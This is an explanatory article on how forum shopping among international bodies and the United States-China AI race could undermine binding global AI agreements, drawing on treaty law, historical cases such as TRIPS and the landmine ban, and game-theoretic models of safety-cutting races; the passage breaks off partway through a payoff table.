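# Forum shopping and the United States-China race as threats to binding global AI agreements

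## Forum shopping, races and binding rules explained

In international politics, forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body seems most likely to give the result one wants. Governments discuss AI rules at the United Nations, in small clubs such as the G7, at summits and, since July 2026, in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai. A government that dislikes the direction of talks in one of these forums can put its effort into another. Companies do something similar, called regulatory arbitrage, when they place their work, or threaten to place it, where the rules are lighter.

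A separate worry is that the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, may each hold back from shared rules, or loosen their own, for fear that the other will pull ahead. This could happen even if neither country wants unsafe AI.

Forum shopping and the United States-China race could both affect whether states can agree on binding AI rules and keep them in force. Either threat is easier to allege than to show, since a government may oppose a treaty simply because it thinks the treaty is bad.

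### What makes an agreement binding

There is no world legislature, so a state normally takes on a treaty duty only by agreeing to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the steps for making a treaty. Negotiators first adopt a text, which settles the wording but does not commit any state to it. By default, every state that took part in the negotiations must consent to the text, but at an international conference two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

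The next step is signature, which is enough to bind a state to some agreements. Major treaties usually also require ratification, a later formal act by which the state consents to be bound. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the time between the two lets a government win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. During that time, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join.

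Even ratification may change little at first. A multilateral treaty typically enters into force only after a fixed number of states have ratified it, and some treaties also require certain kinds of state to be among them. Until then, a state that has ratified owes only the same interim restraint. Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so.

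A treaty with many parties may not bind them all to the same duties, because states can make reservations. A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes some provisions as they apply to itself. States may make reservations unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation defeats the treaty's purpose. The other parties get the same relief in their dealings with the reserving state.

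Two more rules in the Vienna Convention affect the choice of venue. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so no majority of other states can bind the United States or China. A state that joins a newer, looser treaty also remains bound by the old one in its relations with states that belong only to the old one. States can therefore shop for a venue most easily before they have ratified anything.

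Soft law covers the declarations, principles and codes that states endorse without taking on legal duties. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection notes that governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they intend nothing binding, but the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong was a treaty.

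Soft law is quicker to agree, restricts a government less and is easier to revise when nobody knows how a technology will develop. It can also gain force with use, and Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that such texts may come to carry considerable weight in practice. But a state that drops a soft commitment breaches no legal duty, so a nervous rival has less reason to rely on that commitment.

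### Many venues and no hierarchy

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping international bodies that deal with the same issue, with none ranking above the others. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) treats this lack of hierarchy as the concept's central feature. Inside a country, a court, a legislature or an election can usually settle which of two conflicting rules applies. International bodies have no agreed way to do this, and a decision in one can unsettle a decision in another.

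Such complexes grow partly by accident. Adding an institution is often easier than reforming one, and rising powers may prefer a new body to an old one whose voting rights reflect past power relations. These complexes let states experiment and make progress on part of a problem when a full settlement is out of reach. But they also favour governments that can afford to send experts to every meeting, and they make it hard to tell who is responsible when nothing gets done.

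Tallberg and colleagues concluded in 2023 that AI governance fits this description. Geith and colleagues later mapped more than a hundred institutions and found them concentrated in Europe, with only a weak division of labour (summarised in Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*).

One objection is that these bodies do not all deal with the same issue. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) divides the governance of artificial general intelligence into two partly separate spheres with different logics. On this view, only the "low" sphere of commercial AI, with its standards bodies, company ethics boards and European Union law, is a true regime complex. The objection is persuasive for autonomous weapons and shopping chatbots, which have little in common. It is weaker for the most capable general models, because a bank and an army can use the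 same model.

The main venues differ in who may join, how they decide and what their decisions are worth in law:

| Venue | Membership | Decision rule | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | States that have joined the convention | Consensus | Treaty; a new protocol binds the states that accept it |
| United Nations General Assembly | All United Nations members | Majority vote, two-thirds on important questions | Soft law: resolutions on AI recommend |
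| Council of Europe AI convention | Council of Europe members and outside signatories, among them the United States | Ministers adopted the text; each state decides on ratification | Treaty; needs five ratifications to enter into force |
| AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | 47 adherents | Agreement of all OECD members | Soft law |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Seven governments and the European Union | Agreement of all participants | Soft law |
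| AI safety summits | Invited governments | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Soft law |
| Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits | Invited governments | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Soft law |
| WAICO | Any sovereign state, in the proposed design | Still undefined in June 2026 | No binding AI rules in the proposed design |

The Council of Europe's instrument is the only treaty among the general AI instruments that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys. A forum's decision rules matter as much as the legal force of its texts. Under consensus, any participant can block a text. A General Assembly majority can pass one over a great power's objections, but it cannot oblige that power to follow it.

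### Recognising forum shopping

The term "forum shopping" covers several manoeuvres. In the simplest, as described by Alter and Meunier (2009) in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, an actor picks the venue most likely to decide a particular problem in its favour. For instance, governments holding doubtful elections have sought out the monitors they expected to be most lenient. Regime shifting is more ambitious, because the actor moves an issue from one venue to another to change the rules that govern it.

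A dissatisfied coalition can found a new body if no existing one suits it. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, call this competitive regime creation when the purpose is to challenge an established body. Actors can also get one body to adopt a rule that contradicts another's and then follow whichever rule suits them, a tactic known as strategic inconsistency. Or they can threaten to leave for a rival body unless they get concessions.

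Three marks separate forum shopping, as a threat to binding rules, from mere disagreement:

- Venues with overlapping remits were available to the actor.
- The actor chose the one nearer its own preference.
- The choice weakened a stricter process.

Forum shopping requires overlapping venues, so a state that stays away from all of them is not forum shopping. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, gives governments with a trade complaint three options: file with a regional body, file with the World Trade Organization, or do not file at all. Only a choice between the two bodies is forum shopping. Refusing every venue is unilateral action or inaction, which calls for different remedies. Disputes within a single organisation do not count either, and Morse and Keohane exclude conflicting resolutions of the Security Council and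 the General Assembly for this reason.

Evidence of a government's preference has to come from something other than the venue it chose, such as earlier votes, draft texts or public statements. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, and every choice becomes forum shopping. A government may also choose a body for innocent reasons, for example because it has the right experts or meets sooner.

Most accusations of forum shopping will depend on whether the move weakened a stricter process, which means judging what would have happened without it. If the stricter talks had already stalled, leaving them may have done no harm. States can also change venue to get stricter rules, as when they leave a deadlocked disarmament forum to write a tougher treaty among themselves. The definition in Morse and Keohane covers moves in both directions. It requires an established institution, a coalition that shifts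 its activity to a challenger, and a conflict between the rules or practices of the two, but it does not require the challenger to be laxer.

*Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that challenging an international body through a rival one lowers the gains from cooperation at first but can raise them later. Dissatisfied states give something up by making this move, which shows that they are serious and can lead to a compromise that talks alone had not produced. The paper's case studies, including one on development banks, are plausibility tests, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

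It is also unclear how common forum shopping is. Alter and Meunier call it the most discussed consequence of having many venues, though not necessarily the most frequent. They report trade scholar Christina Davis's suggestion that real opportunities to shop may be rarer than academics imagine.

### Races and the logic of two games

The theory of races starts from the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. A state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure the weapons are for defence, so it arms as well, and both end up less secure. The resulting pattern, in which each side speeds up because it expects the other to, is called arms-race dynamics.

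A race to the bottom is a narrower pattern in which rivals successively lower their safety effort or their rules so as not to fall behind. Tallberg and colleagues see this risk in AI because states with less regulation might gain a competitive edge, in which case a level playing field would be in everyone's interest. Rivals may also race at full speed without lowering their standards, and a government may cut rules to please its own industry without considering what happens abroad.

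Game theory helps to say what kind of agreement could stop such a race. Suppose two states each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to cut safety. In the tables that follow, the first number in each cell is the payoff to State A and the second the payoff to State B. The figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B cuts safety |
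|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A cuts safety** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by cutting safety and 4 by being careful. If B cuts safety, A gets 2 by cutting it too and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by cutting safety, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both cut safety and get 2 each, although they would each get 4 if both were careful.

Now let the prize for cutting safety against a careful rival fall from 5 to 3, perhaps because a reckless lead brings accidents that hurt the leader too. The result is a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare:

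| Stag hunt | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A cuts safety** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here care is the best reply to care, since a payoff of 4 is better than 3. But cutting is still the best reply to cutting, so fear that the other side will cut can be enough to produce the bad outcome. If *p* is the chance that B will be careful, care gives A an average of 4*p* and cutting gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so care is better for A when *p* is above two-thirds.

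In the stag hunt, assurance is enough. Each side will be careful if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will be too. Inspections, published test results or a record of kept promises could provide that confidence, and in principle even soft law could. In the prisoner's dilemma, assurance doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will be careful still does better by exploiting that care.

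That game needs enforcement. A certain penalty of more than 1 for cutting safety would turn it into a stag hunt, and a penalty of more than 2 would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. If detection is uncertain, the penalty must be multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A penalty of 3 with a 50% chance of detection is worth 1.5, which is enough to create a stag hunt, but with a 25% chance it is worth only 0.75, which is not. A treaty with strict penalties can therefore fail if verification (the means by which parties check on each other) is weak.

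Repeated play can replace a formal penalty. If a state gains 1 by cheating today but loses 2 in every later round because its rival stops being careful, a patient state will keep its word. This works only if the rival can see the cheating and later rounds still matter. A government that expects one decisive lead in AI may think later rounds won't matter. The real contest may resemble either game, or each country may be playing a different one of the two. Formal models of AI races also include risk and information.

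### How the two threats can feed each other

Rivalry makes governments more likely to want to leave a strict process. A government that fears its competitor will not want rules that the competitor might evade, or a forum where the competitor has many supporters. A choice of venues makes leaving easier. Alter and Meunier observe that a state loses less by giving up any one agreement if a parallel body offers similar benefits. Alter and Raustiala note that a government can also cite one set of commitments it keeps as its reason for ignoring another.

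A friendlier organisation may need to offset only part of a treaty's penalty to undo the agreement. Suppose the treaty always penalises cutting safety by 1.5, mostly through lost access to partners and technology. Cutting safety against a careful rival then yields 3.5, less than the 4 from mutual care, and the agreement can hold. If the friendlier organisation offsets 1 of that loss, the penalty shrinks to 0.5, cutting safety yields 4.5, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. This can happen without anyone breaking the treaty's rules on membership or voting.

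The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects such contests to be especially common between strategic adversaries like the United States and China, and warns that they can weaken wider cooperation. But Alter and Meunier report Davis's hypothesis that overlapping agreements make breaking any one of them more damaging to a state's reputation. And according to Morse and Keohane, an established body that faces a credible threat of exit will normally adapt to keep its members unless some participant can block the change, and under a consensus rule any participant can.

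## How states chose favourable venues in trade and disarmament, 1980s to 2014

Political scientists developed the idea of forum shopping by studying disputes much older than those over AI. The best-known dispute was about patents, and it began in an organization where neither side could get the change it wanted.

### How patents moved into the trade talks

In the late 1970s, American companies began to worry that developing countries gave their inventions too little legal protection. They asked the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, to update its main patent treaty, the Paris Convention. Developing countries resisted. Morse and Keohane recount that in the negotiations of the 1980s, these countries even asked for a lower minimum standard for themselves. WIPO gives each country one vote, so the richer countries could not force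 the change they wanted. By then the companies had persuaded the US government and several others, which went looking for a different venue.

They settled on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), under which governments were about to open a large round of trade negotiations, the Uruguay Round. The September 1986 declaration of the round's aims included intellectual property, but "without prejudice to other complementary initiatives" such as WIPO's. Developing countries took this to mean the talks would mostly cover counterfeit goods. The United States pushed for far broader coverage, partly by threatening trade sanctions outside the talks, and developing countries gave way because they feared exclusion from the new trading system.

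The result was the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which governments adopted in 1994. It was almost identical to a take-it-or-leave-it draft by the GATT secretariat.

The trade venue gave the richer countries linkage between issues and a means of enforcement, neither of which WIPO could provide. The Uruguay Round was a single package, so a government could refuse TRIPS only by also giving up the tariff cuts. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) explains that this let the United States use the size of its market to influence patent law. The round also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has a procedure for settling disputes between members, so a country that ignored its TRIPS duties could now face a formal complaint.

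Poorer states lost the advantage of their numbers and much of their freedom to write their own patent laws. Sell (2010) calls the domestic changes TRIPS required "profound and costly" in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*. The agreement also did little to provide the cheap medicines and protection for indigenous technologies that these countries wanted. They got better access to rich countries' markets in return, and they won a few concessions. For example, TRIPS lets a country protect plant varieties through either patents or an effective system of its own design.

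This was forum shopping in the ordinary sense. Two venues had overlapping remits, and the richer governments' earlier demands in WIPO show what they wanted. But the move replaced loose rules with strict, enforceable ones rather than weakening a stricter process, so TRIPS is an example of powerful states changing venue to bind reluctant ones. It worked because the reluctant states badly wanted something the others controlled. A coalition hoping to bind the United States or China would have much less to withhold.

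### The reply through health, biodiversity and human rights bodies

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer developed the concept of regime shifting in 2004 to describe how developing countries resisted. With the help of non-governmental organisations, they took their case to bodies concerned with public health, biodiversity, plant genetic resources and human rights, whose missions were closer to these countries' interests. They negotiated treaties in some of these bodies and settled for declarations and recommendations in others.

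Alter and Meunier, summarising Helfer, describe how developing countries used those weaker texts. The countries encouraged the World Health Organization to say how governments should balance patents against public health, then cited this soft law when bargaining for exceptions in the WTO, whose rules were binding. They never got the basic requirements of TRIPS relaxed, but they secured more flexibility than American and European companies would have liked and could better resist American pressure for bilateral deals with even stricter terms.

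The biodiversity case fits the pattern less well, because part of the "reply" to TRIPS, the Convention on Biological Diversity, was adopted in 1992, two years before TRIPS. The talks had started under the United Nations Environment Programme with conservation, a priority of industrialised countries. But any state could take part, so developing countries could easily add their own demand that companies making drugs or seeds from a country's plants share the benefits with that country. The US government and many firms saw the convention's language on intellectual property as an attempt to undermine TRIPS.

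Broadly the same countries belong to the convention and to the WTO, yet the two sets of rules are inconsistent. Raustiala and Victor attribute this partly to who attends. Environment ministers dominate the convention, while trade and finance ministers run the WTO. Environment ministries complained at length about patent rules that trade ministers from the same governments had barely begun to review. An inconsistency between venues may therefore reflect a disagreement between ministries rather than a strategy, so it is risky to infer what a government wants from its conduct in a single forum.

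### Who gains from a choice of venues

The patent dispute can support opposite conclusions about whether splitting international law among many bodies favours powerful states. Benvenisti and Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, argue that it mainly does. Their central argument is that separate bodies for separate issues prevent weaker states from trading votes. Weaker states are numerous and want different things, so they rarely agree on any one issue. In a national legislature, such groups overcome this by supporting each other on different issues. A country that cares most about fishing could likewise support its neighbour on medicines in return for help on fishing, but only if the same body handles both.

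Benvenisti and Downs name four strategies that powerful states use to keep international law fragmented. These states prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, negotiate at one-off or infrequent conferences, and give international officials and judges as little independent authority as possible. When a venue becomes too responsive to weaker states, they leave it or create another. The fragmentation looks accidental, so they avoid blame for it. Benvenisti and Downs accept that some of it was accidental, since the narrow design of the agencies created around the Second World War was mostly a product of history.

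The move away from WIPO fits the last of these strategies very well. TRIPS fits the first one badly, since the United States got its way by combining many issues in one large negotiation. Powerful states seem to want whichever arrangement gives them the most leverage, and sometimes that is a broad package. Helfer's case also challenges the theory, because there the weaker states used the extra venues, though Benvenisti and Downs allow that weaker states occasionally succeed this way.

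Alter and Meunier decline to predict who generally benefits from a choice of venues. In the cases they collected, it sometimes helped powerful governments and sometimes helped weaker ones or campaign groups. They argue that overlapping rules matter when governments disagree about a problem, because some governments will block any clarification and each can go on following the rule or reading it prefers. When governments broadly agree, their lawyers will soon resolve conflicts between the rules, and the overlap does little harm.

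The best illustration among these older cases comes from Alexander Betts's work on refugees, and it is also the closest to the threat that now worries people about AI. European states set up parallel venues on migration and on people displaced within their own countries, and used them to make arrangements to keep potential refugees from reaching European territory, where duties under refugee law would have applied. Some people ended up back in places where nobody could assure their safety. The refugee treaty's text never changed and no state had to leave it, so anyone who looked only at signatures and withdrawals would have missed what was happening.

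Raustiala and Victor focus more on how overlap between regimes affects the rules themselves. Like others, they expect states to look for the friendliest forum, but they add that in a crowded field, existing texts limit what can go into a new one, and contradictions build up where two regimes meet. Negotiators often respond with broad wording and leave its meaning to be settled in practice, particularly when a public deadline forces them to agree on something. The compromise on plant varieties came about this way. By contrast, the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had no earlier rules on ozone-depleting chemicals to work around, and they produced precise duties with clear timetables. If Raustiala and Victor are right, a treaty negotiated after many related texts already exist will tend to be vague even when nobody is trying to sabotage it.

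States may also choose a venue with later disputes in mind. Drawing on trade disputes over Mexican brooms and Canadian periodicals, Busch argues that governments choosing between a regional body and the WTO consider the precedent a ruling would set as well as their chances of winning. A WTO precedent bears on all of a country's trade relations, while a regional one bears on only some of them. A government with the same complaint against many countries will want the wider precedent. One that uses similar measures itself will want a narrow precedent or none, since others could use a broad ruling against it. So a state may avoid a strict forum even when it expects to win there.

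Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, found that the hardest trade issues tend to go to WTO rounds or formal disputes, while countries settle easier ones elsewhere. Each side deal may be sensible, but together they leave the global talks with the most difficult questions and fewer governments that have a direct stake in success. This can weaken a broad process even when no state intends it.

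### When dissatisfied states leave

Most governments that dislike an institution stay in it and complain. According to Morse and Keohane, they go further only if a coalition has failed to change the institution from inside and has somewhere else to go. A credible threat to leave usually makes an institution adapt, so a rival process becomes likely only if the members do not believe the threat or someone with a veto blocks the change.

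A dispute over terrorism sanctions shows how much it matters whether states believe a challenge is serious. After the attacks of September 2001, the United Nations Security Council added many names to a list of people whose assets every state had to freeze, and those listed had no real means of appeal. Sweden and others objected, with little effect. Then in 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union regulation that carried out the sanctions, in a case brought by a Saudi national, Yassin Kadi. In 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal. After a second European ruling against the sanctions, the Council strengthened the office in 2011, so that only a consensus of its members (or a referral to the full Council) could override a recommendation to remove a name. By 2013, 26 people had come off the list this way and only three requests had failed.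 France and Britain, both permanent members of the Council, had expected the first judgment but apparently had not thought the danger serious enough to act on.

In 2003, the United States founded the Proliferation Security Initiative with ten partners to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, rather than try to amend the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The year before, a Spanish warship had stopped the *So San*, a North Korean vessel carrying Scud-type missiles, but had to release it two days later because there was no lawful basis for seizing the cargo. Under the law of the sea, a navy usually needs the consent of the country whose flag a ship flies to board it. Amending the convention was impractical, partly because the US Senate had never ratified it, and Washington did not want to undermine a treaty its own navy relied on. Members of the initiative, which is informal, share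 intelligence and sign boarding agreements with the states that register ships.

By November 2012 the initiative had more than 100 participants, including Russia. China stayed out, and had earlier insisted that the Security Council remove every reference to "interdictions" from a 2004 resolution on proliferation. The initiative still had no explicit legal mandate, but it had changed what navies did at sea. Morse and Keohane class it as competitive regime creation, a label that might also apply to China's WAICO.

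*Varieties of contested multilateralism* (2016) proposes judging such moves by who is challenging whom. According to the paper, challenges are likely to do harm when states use them to give themselves more freedom to act, as with the European monetary union, and likely to do good when groups in society use them to restrain the powerful, as with the World Health Organization. The test works well for the refugee case but is less helpful for the Proliferation Security Initiative, where governments gave themselves more freedom to act in order to enforce a goal that most states share.

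### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

In the mid-1990s, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was the only international treaty that regulated landmines, and its provisions were very weak. Many European governments wanted tougher ones, but the CCW works by consensus, and review conferences between 1995 and 2006 produced no significant change.

Some governments and campaign groups therefore opened separate, fast-track talks on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. States signed the resulting Ottawa Convention in December 1997, and it entered into force less than two years later, sooner than any earlier treaty of its kind. Norway then led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. This led to a convention that states signed in Oslo in December 2008. The United States, China and Russia opposed both treaties.

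By negotiating outside the CCW, the willing states got the complete, legally binding bans that it could not give them, and the three largest military powers had no chance to dilute the terms. These states changed venue to strengthen the rules rather than evade them. However, neither ban binds the three powers, which opposed both, and a government can still cite the CCW's looser rules to say it follows international law on these weapons.

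The treaties may still influence states outside them. Morse and Keohane point out that a challenge by weaker states can look symbolic at first but still change what others regard as acceptable. They cite a 1976 resolution in which the United Nations General Assembly objected to International Monetary Fund loans to apartheid South Africa. It could not stop the loans, but it may have contributed to the shift in opinion that later led to restrictions on them. A mine ban could influence states outside it in the same way, though the effect would be slow and hard to separate from other causes.

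States also discuss autonomous weapons in the CCW, so the Ottawa and Oslo treaties are an obvious precedent. How well it applies depends on which states would stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons and how much of the danger comes from them.

### An invented example with ten states

Suppose ten states are negotiating a safety rule. State 1 supports any rule up to strictness 1 and rejects anything stricter, State 2 has a limit of 2, and so on up to State 10.

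Consensus produces a rule of 1, because State 1 will accept nothing stricter. A two-thirds vote needs seven of the ten states, and the strictest rule seven can support is 4, which States 4 to 10 would accept. If the six strictest states form a club, they can agree on 5.

However, a vote does not bind the states that lose it. States 1, 2 and 3 can decline to ratify the rule of strictness 4, which would leave seven states under it, while the club's rule covers six. A crude way to compare the results is to multiply a rule's strictness by the share of the dangerous activity it covers. If each state carries out a tenth of the activity, the club scores slightly higher (5 × 60% = 3) than the two-thirds vote (4 × 70% = 2.8), and consensus scores lowest (1 × 100% = 1).

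Now suppose that two main developers carry out 40% of the activity each, and the other eight states 2.5% each. If the developers are the two most willing states, the club does even better, with a score of 4.5. The last two columns of the table put them among the four least willing instead:

| Route | Strictness | States bound | Score, equal activity | Score, developers are States 3 and 4 | Score, developers are States 1 and 2 |
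|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two-thirds vote | 4 | 7 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Club of six | 5 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The club's rule is as strict as before, but it now covers only 15% of the activity and scores lower than even the weak consensus rule. The two-thirds vote does well in one of the two cases only because State 4, a developer, is just willing enough to join.

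Rivalry could undo that result too. If State 4 votes for the rule but will not ratify unless its competitor, State 3, does the same, and State 3 refuses, both developers stay out and the score drops from 2.2 to 0.6. The fear of falling behind causes this drop even though no state has gone to another venue.

Linkage of the kind that produced TRIPS has the opposite effect. States 3 and 4, the two large states, might accept strictness 5 to keep access to a market or technology they need, but only if the six small states in the club control it. If both accepted, the rule would cover 95% of the activity and score 4.75, the best result so far.

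The score also assumes that doubling a rule's strictness makes up for halving its coverage. This is roughly reasonable for landmines, because each army that gives them up spares some people whatever other armies do. It would be a poor assumption for a technology with which a single developer outside the treaty could cause a worldwide disaster. In that case, a modest rule that binds the main developers could be worth more than a strict one that leaves them out.

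## Models of races that reduce safety, 2013 to 2026

A developer outside a treaty is most dangerous if competition gives it a reason to neglect safety. Since 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of when this happens. Most of these models derive the payoffs from features of the race, such as how far ahead one side is, how much the other minds losing and what each knows about its rival, whereas the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt start from a fixed set of payoffs.

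### A race between two teams

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

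A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival win.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It then wins and expects a payoff of about *s* − Δ, the chance that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*) × *s*. So it undercuts the leader when

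*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore keep its safety only as high as Δ/*e* (or 1, if Δ/*e* is more than 1).

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's maximum safety without being overtaken is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader tried for 0.6, the laggard would overtake, because its expected payoff would be 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from holding back. With the same gap and enmity of 0.2, the maximum is 0.2/0.2 = 1, so the leader can be completely safe.

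The laggard never wins in this version of the model. The leader cuts safety only because the laggard would otherwise overtake it. Halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the leader's advantage. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing technology or merging their projects.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which the teams know different amounts. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill mostly decides the race, and a low µ means that a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

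| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. With two teams, each then has an even chance of winning anyway, so cutting corners would add risk to a victory it might have had safely. With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance and so less to lose by cutting corners, and the first figure in the table rises from 0% to 60%.

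The last two columns show that public information is more dangerous than private information in the first row but less dangerous in the second. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, so a reckless winner emerges only if every team is weak. If teams also know each other's capability, two of them only have to be close for a reckless winner to emerge. When µ is high, close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, which is why public information is worse in the first row. The paper's summary, that danger rises the more teams know, is therefore too broad.

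Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, luck also matters, but less so as the "decisiveness" of the race, *m*, increases. The leader's odds of winning are exp(*m* × lead) to 1, so a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20.

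More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety gives a state a larger gain in its chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. This knowledge can let states relax if their capabilities are far apart, but gives them a reason to slash safety if they are close. In the paper's worked example, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The result matters for any treaty that relies on inspections, since inspectors may reveal how capable a state is as well as whether it is complying.

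The paper matches the model to four historical cases. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States raced to catch up, and by 1961, when it learned that this belief was wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, the Soviet lead was public and small, and the United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden and set off no race. Most states that could have built nuclear weapons accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, knowing that they were far behind.

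These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, because there is only one case for each combination of gap and information. Also, the danger in the missile case came mostly from the build-up of weapons, whereas the model is about accidents with a technology that a state deployed too early.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states can wait and learn, whereas each team in the models above makes only one choice. Each state's knowledge can rise from level 1 to level 3, at which the technology is perfectly safe. Until then, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A disaster lowers each state's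 payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's by *e*, which is always less than 1.

In one of their examples, *e* is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. What the two states do depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time a state deploys it:

- Below about 17%, both states deploy it immediately.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys a weaker version.
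- Above about 20%, both wait unless the laggard catches up.

With the draft's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 18% just below the first threshold, 9% just above it and 4% beyond the second. So if engineers reduced the risk of a single deployment from 21% to 16%, the overall risk would rise from about 4% to 17%.

Stafford and colleagues use the term "risk compensation" to describe how a modest safety improvement can tempt states to use a technology they would otherwise have left alone. Once states would deploy the most powerful version anyway, every further safety improvement helps. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner, so safety research is less likely to backfire between them than between states with little enmity.

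The model also differs from the 2013 model with public information, in which a wider gap always makes the race safer. Here the laggard has some chance of winning from behind, and it will gamble if enmity is high and its weaker technology is good enough. In that case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from technology it understands better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has almost no chance of winning, a close race is more dangerous. Holding a rival back could therefore reduce or increase the risk.

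Both results assume that each state knows exactly how advanced the other is. They also assume the least dangerous outcome where the model allows several, but real rivals might fail to coordinate on it.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, presents a related model in which a laggard may agree not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries. The bargain needs no outside enforcer. But when the rewards for leading are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

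### When regulation of a race helps or harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) finds that universal caution makes a group of rivals better off only under certain conditions. In its model, an unsafe team works faster than a safe one but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy is doing better.

The arithmetic is simplest when the prize is very large and within reach. Suppose that unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast. Measure the prize per unit of time, so that a safe team that wins alone gets 1 and two safe teams that finish together get 0.5 each. An unsafe team reaches the prize sooner, which makes it worth 1.5, but it keeps the prize only if there is no setback. With a 60% chance of a setback, the payoffs are:

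| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.6 |
| **A is unsafe** | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

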